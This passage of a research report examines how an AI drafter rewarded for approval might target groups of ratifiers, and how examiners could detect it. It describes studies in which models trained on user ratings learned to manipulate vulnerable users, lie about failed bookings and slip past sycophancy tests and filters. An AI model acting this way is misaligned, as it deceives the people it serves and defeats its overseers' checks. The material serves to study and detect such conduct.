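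Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the calculation in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, and P is 0.07. They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

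Odds can make these effects look larger than they are. An 81.2% rise in the odds, starting from an even contest, raises the tailored GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 64.4%, leaving out ties. Against untailored GPT-4, the same conversion gives the tailored version a win rate of about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. On these numbers, tailoring quite likely has a real benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

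Later papers have been careless with the figure. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) quotes the 81.2% without naming the comparison. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first give the comparison correctly, but later call it an increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation and use it to set their sample size. Carrella and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's advantage "dropped significantly" without personal data, a claim that the corrected analysis does not support.

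Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference between GPT-4's tailored and untailored debate arguments in features such as length, tone and analytical language. They suspect that tailoring instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, an examiner who looked only for changes of style in a draft could miss the targeting, because it would lie in the choice of reasons.

### Personalised conversation and text in 2026

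Experiments in 2026 have not settled how much tailoring adds. One by Yazan and colleagues resembles a vote on an unfamiliar proposal. The researchers asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for an invented city facing flooding. Participants then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with terms and analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. The researchers separately varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

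The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. On a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, tailoring alone reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points, and so did warmth alone. An assistant with both did about as well as the neutral, untailored one. How the assistant explained things had no detectable effect on decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards.

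This result counts against tailoring that only reframes an argument around the reader's interests. It is weaker evidence about tailoring to personality or moral values, which the assistant did not use, or about a drafter that picks different reasons for different people. Announcing the tailoring may also have made people wary.

Tailoring to people's stated political views has a similarly mixed record. Yazan and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective of several strategies, until a further experiment added a group without it and found no significant difference. In the much larger British experiments on political conversation, tailoring with information that included people's own views added 0.43 points. Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues, and the texts GPT-4 tailored to each reader's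 profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment included no untailored GPT-4 texts, so it can't show how tailoring changed their effect, only that tailoring does not guarantee persuasion.

The largest recent effect comes from the smallest study, *Sensed but Not Told*, in which 24 people in virtual-reality headsets debated with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew this, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its side when it had them (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). But the researchers also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone in the conversations with signals and not in the others, which may explain part of the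 effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. A private conversation might be able to adapt to reactions that no profile contains, but the estimate is too imprecise for an examiner to use.

### Traits to measure in ratifiers and the gaps to expect

Moral foundations are probably the most useful traits to measure, because a value proposal consists of moral commitments and a drafter can easily change the reasons it gives for them. Fairness, loyalty and authority have the best support. Political ideology is a simpler substitute. One question can measure it, and liberals and conservatives preferred different speeches. However, people who care about fairness may approve of a fair rule even if nobody argues for it, so their approval of the plain version matters a great deal.

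Openness comes next. It has the most consistent evidence in political messages, and the 12-question measure is short. Tailoring to extraversion worked just as reliably in the experiments by Matz and colleagues, but with ads for phones and trainers, so it deserves less priority. Agreeableness is hard to justify because messages written for it had no effect, and Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may respond more to persuasion of any kind, which would produce an approval gap without targeting. Yazan and colleagues found no link between any Big Five trait and how much people's confidence changed.

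An examiner should also record ratifiers' opinions of the commitments before they read the draft, since those opinions affect how far they can move. The traits can be measured long beforehand. In the final study by Matz and colleagues, personality scores from six to nine months earlier had an average correlation of 0.88 with new scores. The fairness questionnaire was less reliable than the others, and errors in sorting people into groups would make a real gap look smaller.

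The next table converts the ratings into percentages of the scale's full range, so 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 1%. The figure for Simchon and colleagues compares people one standard deviation above average in openness with people one standard deviation below, assuming an ad that suits the first group.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads that ChatGPT rewrote, high against low openness | 1.5 |
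| Simchon and colleagues | Real ads, high against low openness | 3.5 to 4 |
| Carrella and colleagues | Real ads, matched against unmatched | 4 to 5 |
| Matz and colleagues | Tailored against generic ads | 3 (trainers) and 7 (trip) |

The figures from Carrella and colleagues come from people at the extremes of openness. If the trait follows a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom 30% are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.6 for the top and bottom halves. An examiner who split all the ratifiers in half by openness would therefore expect a gap about a third smaller.

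A common text aimed at one end of a trait could plausibly produce an uplift gap of one to four points between the halves, and perhaps five between the extremes, which is about the same range as for demographic targeting. Separate explanations for each ratifier might produce seven points if they worked as well as the ads for Rome, or a negative effect if they worked like the flood-barrier assistant. These figures assume that approval moves roughly in line with ratings. For a yes-or-no vote, correcting a typical mismatch has an effect of about 2.5 points in the simulation by Simchon and colleagues. The simulation's 11.4-point figure would apply only to the few people whom the text suited worst.

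## Which ratifiers a drafter that seeks approval would aim at

A drafter whose reward depends on approval may gain more by persuading some ratifiers than others. Its best targets depend on the approval rule and on what it knows about the ratifiers. Training on people's ratings can teach a model to target people without anyone telling it to.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are attractive training data because AI companies get them for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users. Some users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drinking. Others wanted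 help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or a view on a political question.

In each round of training, the model replied to a new batch of opening messages. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only good and bad examples, to train the model to write more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

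At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to gamble and steal, and reporting successful bookings when the booking tool had failed. These replies earned better ratings than honest ones.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. Gameable users rewarded the model for endorsing their bad habits, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other users rewarded sound advice, and their profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their bad habits, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were even smaller.

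Even at a share of 2%, a company with a million ratings would have 20,000 from such users, and the model earns the highest reward only by treating the two kinds of user differently.

In a follow-up experiment, the profiles didn't mention gullibility and differed only in favourite colour. Half the users were gameable and liked red, and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullible people. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

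In another version, the opening messages didn't show which kind of user the model was talking to, so it had to work that out from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users. A drafter that discusses a proposal with each ratifier might likewise find out who is easy to persuade without a profile of anyone.

The colour experiment is artificial, since no real trait separates persuadable people so cleanly. But it shows that a model will use any trait that predicts ratings, including traits an examiner would never think to record.

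### Tests and safeguards that missed the targeting

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. With 2% gameable users, the difference in scores disappeared, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Good scores on general tests are therefore weak evidence that a drafter treats all ratifiers alike.

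The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This often helped, but it worked poorly in the booking conversations, even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors. The trained model largely stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several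 films can be tiring. Carroll compares the problem to "whack a mole", because the reward for manipulation remains after each fix.

A company might similarly filter flattery and false claims out of its drafter's training data. If approval remained the reward, the drafter could still learn to choose true reasons that appeal to the groups whose votes it needs, which would be hard to filter out.

Asking the drafter why a paragraph is there may not help much either, and a sincere-sounding answer should carry little weight. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even if it had to misread the user's situation. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

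### What a drafter has to know about the people who rate it

These results come from small models and simulated users. Williams and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again found harmful behaviour. Some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They respond that the behaviour could arise even if only a small minority of real people gave feedback of this kind. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

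Real people probably don't divide neatly into gameable and other users. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's vulnerability to manipulative text varied with its framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. It concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. A ratifier might resist an emotional defence of one commitment but accept an expert's endorsement of another, which would make the targeted group harder to define in advance.

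Evidence from real users shows reward-seeking but not targeting. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from users. Users had often given that reaction to messages with a phrase like "bye, sending love!", so the models began to say goodbye more. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training. This confirms that real ratings can reinforce a superficial habit, but the change was in the models' replies overall, and a habit of this sort would raise approval without favouring any group.

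A small group of raters can also change what a model tells everyone. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a little malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's answers. If an organised group rated early drafts this way, the final draft might suit that group unusually well. The group's uplift could then be higher than other groups' because it had influenced the drafter, rather than because the drafter had influenced it.

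Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't exploit one annotator's weaknesses and has to rely on tactics that work on average. Carroll concludes from this that any information about specific raters gives a model something to exploit, while weaknesses that everyone shares can't be hidden from it.

Withholding profiles from the drafter should therefore make it harder to target ratifiers through separate explanations, as long as the drafter doesn't also talk to them. It gives less protection when everyone reads the same text. Suppose a sentence raises approval by ten points among a tenth of ratifiers and has no effect on the rest. Overall approval rises by one point, so training on anonymous votes could reinforce the sentence even if the drafter had no information about which ratifiers the sentence had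 swayed. The signal would be faint, though, because with approval near 50%, it takes about 20,000 votes on each version before a one-point difference is twice its standard error.

### How the approval rule changes the target

Economists have studied which voters a sender would try to persuade under different rules. In most of their models, the sender decides how to produce information but can't misreport it. Voters know how the sender produced it and draw the correct conclusions. Real ratifiers are less rational, so the models are better guides to whom a drafter would target than to how much it would gain.

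Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, assume that a politician wants a proposal to pass whether or not it is good. Nobody knows yet how the proposal will turn out. The politician chooses a test, such as a pilot scheme, and everyone sees the result. The proposal passes if at least a fixed number of voters approve it, and a voter who is exactly undecided votes yes.

One of their examples has three voters, A, B and C, who decide by majority. In each of three equally likely situations, the proposal gives a different voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Without more information, every voter expects to lose 0.3 on average and votes no. If the test revealed the exact situation, the two losers would vote no. But the politician can choose a test that rules out only one situation. If it reveals that C will not be the winner, A and B each have an even chance of gaining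 1.1 or losing 1. Their expected gain is 0.05, so they vote yes and outvote C.

In every situation, such a test can truthfully name one of the losers, so the proposal always passes. On average, all three voters are worse off than they would be without the test. The politician tells everyone the same true thing and still wins over a particular pair each time. A drafter could do something similar in a common text by choosing which consequences of a commitment to describe.

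The winning pair also changes with the situation. An examiner therefore needs to compare the groups' uplifts separately for each proposal, because averages over many votes might show no favoured group if the drafter won over different groups on different proposals.

Alonso and Câmara show that this strategy depends on the politician being able to win without every vote. If every voter has to approve, no voter is worse off on average with the politician's information than without it. Under a simple majority, at least half the voters gain nothing from the information and may be worse off.

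Private messages can give a sender more power than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) constructs a vote among seven people that a sender is certain to win with private messages and has no chance of winning with a public one. Titova finds that even when senders can use only hard evidence, targeted advertising can let them win elections they couldn't win through public disclosure. She finds this more likely when the electorate is more polarised. Separate explanations may therefore be most useful to a drafter when groups disagree sharply about a value proposal.

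Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, model a majority vote in which voting yes has a bigger personal downside for some voters than for others. A sender seeking approval writes to each voter privately. In the sender's best plan, voters with a small downside are more likely than others to vote yes when yes is the wrong choice. For a ratifier, the downside might be the awkwardness of endorsing a rule that friends or fellow believers dislike. Under this model, the drafter would most often mislead the ratifiers who find it easiest to vote yes.

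*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, models voters who differ in how much convincing they need. The sender again builds several winning coalitions. Each voter belongs to more than one and can't tell from her own message which coalition she is in. Ratifiers who received separate explanations would be in the same position unless they compared them.

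A sender who knows how each voter leans has no reason to spend effort on its supporters. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) works this out for a choice between A and B when either is equally likely to be right. Each voter has a private hint that is correct with probability q, which is more than one half. The sender wants A to win even if B is right. In that case, a share 1 − q of voters have the wrong hint and already favour A, so the sender tells them nothing more. The remaining share, q, lean towards B. They will trust a message in favour of A only if such messages are right often enough, which limits the sender to misleading a fraction (1 − q)/q of them. The total vote for A is:

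- (1 − q) + q × (1 − q)/q = 2(1 − q)

If the hints are right 70% of the time, A wins with 60% of the vote even though B is right, but if they are right 80% of the time, A loses with 40%. All of the persuasion goes to people who would otherwise have voted no, so it would show up as increased approval in groups that lean against the proposal.

However, a drafter may not need detailed knowledge of voters. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study majority votes in large electorates where people have private preferences and some information of their own. They show that a sender that doesn't know the voters in detail can still bring about any outcome it likes in at least one equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by changing their vote. A drafter could therefore win a majority vote without targeting, so an uplift gap of zero would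 not show that the vote was free of manipulation.

When everyone must approve, the sender focuses on the voters who are hardest to persuade. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, assume that each voter cares about a different aspect of a project, and that a project good in one aspect is more likely to be good in the others. Some voters would lose more from a bad project, so they need stronger evidence. When the sender can base each voter's evidence on all the aspects, it designs the evidence around the most demanding voters and leaves them only just willing to approve. The more lenient voters also approve, and they expect to benefit. If the aspects are always good or bad together, the sender needs to consider only the most demanding voter.

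Bardhi and Guo also consider the case where each voter sees evidence only about their own aspect. The most lenient voters then approve whatever the evidence shows, and more demanding voters receive more precise information. The strictest may learn the full truth about their aspect, because their informed approval reassures everyone else. A large uplift in the most sceptical group may therefore mean that the drafter answered the group's doubts well rather than manipulated it.

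None of these models requires a majority within every group. The closest match is unanimity with each group treated as one voter, which suggests that a drafter that needed a majority in every group would concentrate on the groups that like the proposal least.

### Three groups under two approval rules

Suppose three equally large groups approve the plain version at rates of 55%, 45% and 30%, and 50% approval is enough to pass. The table shows how a drafter could succeed under each rule with the least uplift over the plain version.

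| Group | Plain version | Draft under overall majority | Uplift | Draft under majority in every group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | 65% | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50% | 20 |
| All ratifiers | 43.3% | 50% | 6.7 | 51.7% | 8.3 |

An overall majority requires the three rates to add up to 150, and the plain version reaches 130. The drafter can gain the other 20 points wherever they are easiest to gain, which here is entirely in group 2. The raw gap between groups 2 and 3 grows from 15 points on the plain version to 35 on the draft, so anyone who has the plain version for comparison can see the targeting in the vote count.

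When every group has to approve, the drafter adds nothing to approval in group 1, 5 points in group 2 and 20 points in group 3. This 20-point difference in uplift between groups 1 and 3 narrows their approval gap from 25 points on the plain version to 5 on the draft. An examiner who looked only for uneven approval would therefore be least suspicious of this vote, even though it is the one in which the drafter worked hardest on one group.

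The drafter's choice is also easier to predict under this rule. Each group below 50% needs an uplift of 50 minus its approval of the plain version, and the others need none. Under an overall majority, the 20 points could just as well have come from group 1 or group 3. Starting approval is little help in predicting which group would be easiest to sway. If opinions in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, a push that raised group 2 from 45% to 49% would also raise group 1 by about 4 points and group 3 by about 3.6. The easiest group to sway is more likely to be one for which the drafter happens to have a good argument. A group that already approves at 90% would be a poor choice, since the same push would add less than 2 points.

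A drafter seeking an overall majority can usually ignore small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the ratifiers, raising its approval by 20 points adds only one point to the overall result. But if every group has a veto, the drafter may give that same small group most of its attention. Approval is also hardest to measure in small groups, because few of their members take part in any vote.

An uplift of 20 points in one group is much more than tailoring has achieved in experiments, where gaps of one to five points were more typical. Gaps that small matter only in close votes. If the three groups started at 52%, 49% and 46%, a drafter could get an overall majority with 3 extra points in total, or a majority in every group with uplifts of 0, 1 and 4 points. Both are within the range typical of experiments.

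Larger gains in approval among groups that start low don't prove that the drafter was following the rule, because people who initially disagree may move further even when a text isn't targeted. But if the text weren't targeted, there would be no reason for approval to stop rising at 50%.

### Approval that stops just above the threshold

If a drafter does only as much as the rule requires, approval rates should bunch just above the threshold. In the example, two of the three groups finish at exactly 50%. In Alonso and Câmara's model, when one voter decides alone, the politician gives her just enough information to make her indifferent between yes and no, and she votes yes. That is a reason to expect something similar here, but the result concerns one person's beliefs, and extending it to the percentage of a group that approves is an inference.

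Bunching shows up only across many results, such as a series of votes or one vote with many groups. If ten groups finished within two points of the 50% line, and each were equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more would finish above it by chance about 1% of the time. The clearest sign would be a shortage of groups just below 50% and an excess just above it. If the same groups' approval of the plain version showed no such jump, the drafting process must have responded to the threshold somehow.

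A drafter can't predict votes exactly, so it would do better to aim for a margin above the threshold. Even if it knew the true rate of approval in the population, it would have to aim for about 52.6% to be 95% sure of a majority among 1,000 randomly chosen ratifiers, or about 54.5% for a group of 333. Bunching would then occur a few points above the threshold and over a wider range, where it is harder to recognise.

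The theory doesn't always predict narrow wins either. Bardhi and Guo find that when a proposal can pass without unanimity, a sender using private messages does best by usually aiming for more approvals than it needs. Voters in their model consider what would happen if their own vote were decisive. The sender can therefore tell nearly everyone to approve nearly all the time, and make a single vote decisive only when approving is in that voter's interest. *Persuading Strategic Voters* similarly finds that without a unanimity requirement, the sender's best plan leaves no voter with a decisive vote. Both a one-vote surplus and a landslide would satisfy that condition.

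In these models, the sender can gain extra approval without giving anything up. Bunching is more likely when extra approval requires a sacrifice, for instance because each sentence written for group 3 loses some support in group 1. Bunching also depends on how the developer rewards the drafter. A drafter that is rewarded only when a proposal passes gains nothing from further approval once the proposal is safely past the threshold. If the reward is the average rating, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the drafter has no reason to stop at the threshold.

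Honest drafting can also produce bunching. A committee that revises a proposal after each failed vote and stops at the first success will often finish just above the approval threshold, and so will negotiators who concede only what a reluctant group demands. Earlier versions of the proposal can help distinguish honest drafting from an attempt to win over particular ratifiers. The reluctant group may have won real concessions if the commitments changed between versions, but persuasion is the more likely explanation if only the reasons given for them changed.

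## Separating persuasion from real differences in values

An examiner can use a plain version of a proposal to measure how much groups already disagree about its commitments. Surveys suggest this is worth doing, because existing differences in what groups want from AI are often larger than the differences targeting is likely to create.

### How far groups differ without persuasion

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries before they talked with 21 language models. Participants rated the importance of qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. People disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

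The participants also wrote a few sentences describing the principles they thought an AI system should always follow. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers by the values people asked for and looked for differences between groups. The table shows seven of the larger differences in percentage points, with rough 95% intervals based on the reported standard errors.

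| Group | Value requested | Share of all respondents | Difference from other respondents | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Helpfulness, friendship and love | 23% | −12.5 | −17 to −8 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Politeness | 22% | −11.2 | −18 to −5 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% | +11.9 | 6 to 18 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | 49% | +10.7 | 3 to 19 |
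| Latin America | Truthfulness | 49% | −13.3 | −23 to −3 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | 12% | +19.2 | 9 to 29 |
| Germanic Europe | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% | +21.4 | 11 to 32 |

Most of these differences are several times larger than the one to five points that targeting would typically add to a gap. However, they reflect what people thought to mention, and someone who didn't mention politeness would rarely vote against it, so gaps in approval could be much smaller. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also call their analysis exploratory. They used the same answers to choose the group comparisons and to estimate them, which tends to exaggerate the differences that remain.

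Some commitments divide people more than others. About 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI system will say or do. Of these, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, sometimes as censorship. By contrast, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports relatively low polarisation in its process for gathering principles from the public. *What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's review of opinion surveys, reports that differences between countries in attitudes to AI "can be stark".

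Country averages can't replace a plain version of the proposal, though. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between chatbot replies that varied in how traditional or secular they were and in whether they put security or self-expression first. In every country, a substantial share of people preferred each combination. An examiner therefore has to measure what the ratifiers in a given vote think of the proposal's commitments.

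### Writing and checking the plain versions

The examiner first turns the draft into a list of commitments, including any exceptions, and leaves out the reasons. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of language models, similarly kept each policy's title and action fixed and changed only the list of consequences between a version meant to evoke sadness and one meant to evoke anger.

A language model can help make the list, but a person should check it. Bell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to split people's written instructions into single principles. In their published example, a participant gives four instructions and the model returns three principles, leaving out "Always be respectful." *C3AI* (2025) used a model to reword 185 statements as principles, and 88.5% needed no correction. At that rate, a proposal with 20 commitments would contain about two errors.

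Removing a reason can also change what readers think the commitment is. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that people who learn one thing about a scenario also revise their beliefs about the rest of it. For instance, calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. If the reason given for a ban on tracking is violent former partners, readers may assume that the police are exempt. A plain version without that reason might seem to bind the police too, so the list has to specify whether it does.

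Three or four people should then write plain versions from the list, without seeing the draft or one another's work. Ideally they belong to the groups being compared, and at least one dislikes the proposal. Several AI models would be a poor substitute because they tend to write alike. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same everyday requests in English, and the replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. Restating a rule leaves less room for such a slant than giving advice does, but a slant shared by all the plain versions would be hard to notice.

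Before the vote, a separate sample of people should read either the draft or a plain version of it and apply what they read to specific cases. Asking only whether they agree isn't enough, because people use the same word for different things. Nearly half the PRISM respondents asked for truthfulness, but some wanted sourced claims, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted facts, even unpopular ones. It might be useful to ask the sample whether an AI system that follows a truthfulness rule should present a view that most experts reject.

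A problem arises when members of group A take the draft and the plain version to mean different things. It doesn't matter if groups A and B answer such questions differently, since a group's uplift compares its members only with one another. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes using public feedback to revise the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and separates clarifications of the wording from changes of principle. The same distinction is useful here. If the draft only clarifies a commitment, the examiner can add the clarification to the plain version, but if it changes the commitment, the two texts are different proposals and the comparison fails.

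The examiner can also have a model apply each version to the same cases, since the text will govern a model. C3AI found that the odds of a principle leading a small model to the reply people preferred were 27% higher when the principle was worded positively rather than negatively. "Be reliable" and "don't be unreliable" may therefore work as different rules. OpenAI warns that such results depend on which model interprets the text, so this test should only supplement the test that uses human readers.

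### Recording groups and assigning the texts

The examiner should record ratifiers' age, politics, moral values and other relevant traits before they see any text. PRISM collected a full profile of each participant before the first conversation. Someone who has just read a religious defence of a rule might describe themselves as more religious than they otherwise would. The draft's readers who call themselves religious would then be a different mix of people from the plain version's readers who do. It is better still to collect the profiles some days earlier, so that a question about religion doesn't make a religious appeal more effective, and to keep the profiles from the drafter.

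Next, the examiner divides the ratifiers into groups, such as young and old, and randomly assigns the members of each group to read the draft or one of the plain versions. Randomizing within each group gives every text the same share of young and old readers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in responses to the versions themselves, plus some random noise. If ratifiers could choose between the full draft and a short summary, the two sets of readers would also differ in patience and interest.

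Everything else about the vote should be identical, including who appears to support the proposal. *An Unclear Gap* (Roush and Sood, 2026) showed Americans the same small falls in unemployment and inflation but credited them to either a president of one party or a Congress of the other. People rated the figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the opposing party. If the draft carried a company's name and the plain version didn't, trust in the company could create an uplift gap.

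Each ratifier should read only one text and then vote. With the simpler method of asking ratifiers whether the draft changed their minds, supporters in group A might say it did when they had agreed with it all along. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how their attitudes changed often report their current attitude instead.

The vote also needs several checks on whether people read the text. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes a method that requires at least three. In one of its examples, an experiment on whether people would tolerate a Ku Klux Klan rally after reading different news articles about it, inattention may have made the effect of the articles look smaller. Differences in attention can also create an uplift gap. Suppose a draft raises approval by 10 points among people who read it. If everyone in group A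 reads it but 40% of group B skips it, the uplift will be 10 points in A and only 6 in B. Group A will seem more persuadable even though nobody targeted it.

Some commitments will be so popular that a yes-or-no vote can't show a difference between groups. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions of rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were readily satisfied with written policies, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Results varied more when the task was to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Real people may be harder to please, but an examiner could add a similar budget question and see whether the draft shifts one group's priorities more than another's.

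All of this works best as a trial vote before the binding one, so that everyone's binding vote is on the same text. The drafter shouldn't see the trial results before the binding vote, since they would show which passages work on which group. The examiner can be open with ratifiers about the trial's purpose. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson found that telling some participants what the researchers were trying to find did not alter the results, in studies with more than 12,000 people. Openness may also matter to the ratifiers, because 18% of PRISM respondents said without prompting that AI should not be biased or try to influence its users.

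### Two worked cases

The table shows two imaginary votes, with approval in per cent and differences in percentage points.

| Vote | Measure | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approval of the draft | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| First | Approval of the plain version | 76% | 46% | 30 |
| First | Uplift | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | Approval of the draft | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| Second | Approval of the plain version | 50% | 65% | −15 |
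| Second | Uplift | 20 | 3 | 17 |

In the first vote, the 30-point gap already appears on the plain version, so the draft's advocacy added nothing to it.

Equal uplifts don't always mean equal persuasiveness. The draft raised approval by 4 percentage points in both groups, but it won over one in six of the people who rejected the plain version in group A (24% of the group) and only about one in thirteen in group B (54%). The examiner should decide before the vote whether to compare percentage points or another measure, because choosing afterwards could determine the verdict.

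In the second vote, group A's approval was 15 points below group B's for the plain version and 2 points above it for the draft. That 17-point uplift gap is larger than tailoring has usually produced in experiments, so it is worth checking whether the plain version left out something that matters to group A.

The persuasion mattered most if ratification requires a majority in every group. With groups of equal size, the plain version has 57.5% support overall but the support of only half of group A, so under that rule it could fail by a single vote.

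### Drafts written without information about the ratifiers

An uplift gap can also arise without targeting, if the best arguments happen to suit one group. To test for this, the examiner can ask the drafter for a generic draft that argues for the same commitments but uses no information about the ratifiers. Some members of each group then read it in place of the original.

If 54% of group A and 69% of group B approve the generic draft in the second vote, both uplifts are 4 points, and the 17-point gap appears only when the drafter knows who will vote. If 69% of group A and 67% of group B approve it instead, the uplifts are 19 and 2 points. The gap is again 17 points, so knowing who would vote did not change it.

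Write G for the share of a group that approves the generic draft, and D for the original draft as before. The effect of the information on the uplift gap is:

- (D₁ − G₁) − (D₂ − G₂)

Approval of the plain version cancels out, so the plain version's wording doesn't affect this result. The plain version is still needed to measure how much either draft persuades people beyond what the commitments themselves do.

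Both drafts have to start from the fixed list, because a drafter that knows its audience may change the commitments as well as the reasons. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) compared how a model answered a political questionnaire when reporting a voter's own position and when trying to win that voter over. For a voter who valued authority, the model's answers on social issues shifted by 9.28 points on average when trying to persuade and 7.53 when reporting the voter's position. A drafter might likewise exaggerate what a group wants and offer a stronger rule than the group would ask for.

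The examiner should use several generic drafts, because a single draft could suit group A by chance. The model that writes them should not have been trained on earlier votes by the same groups, since it may have learned from those votes what persuades them. Some systems interview people before writing. In one process that Anthis and colleagues tested, a single AI model interviewed the participant and then wrote the policy. In such cases, the examiner could have a fresh copy of the model write the generic drafts from the commitments that emerged from the interviews, without seeing the interviews themselves.

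### Explanations exchanged between groups

If each ratifier gets a personal explanation, the examiner can give explanations written for group B to some members of group A, and vice versa. Like the mismatched messages in the 2024 experiment on political messages, these swapped explanations show whether an explanation works because it fits its reader or because it would work on anyone.

Suppose 70% of group A approves after reading its own explanations and 58% after reading group B's, while 68% of group B approves after reading its own and 66% after reading group A's. Approval is 12 points higher in group A and 2 points higher in group B when people read their own group's explanations, which suggests that the fit between explanation and group affects approval, especially in A.

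Now suppose group A approves at 70% with its own explanations and 60% with B's, while group B approves at 66% with its own and 76% with A's. Approval is 10 points higher with A's explanations in both groups. The drafter may have put more effort into persuading group A, or found a better argument for that group, but matching the explanations to the reader's group adds no further approval.

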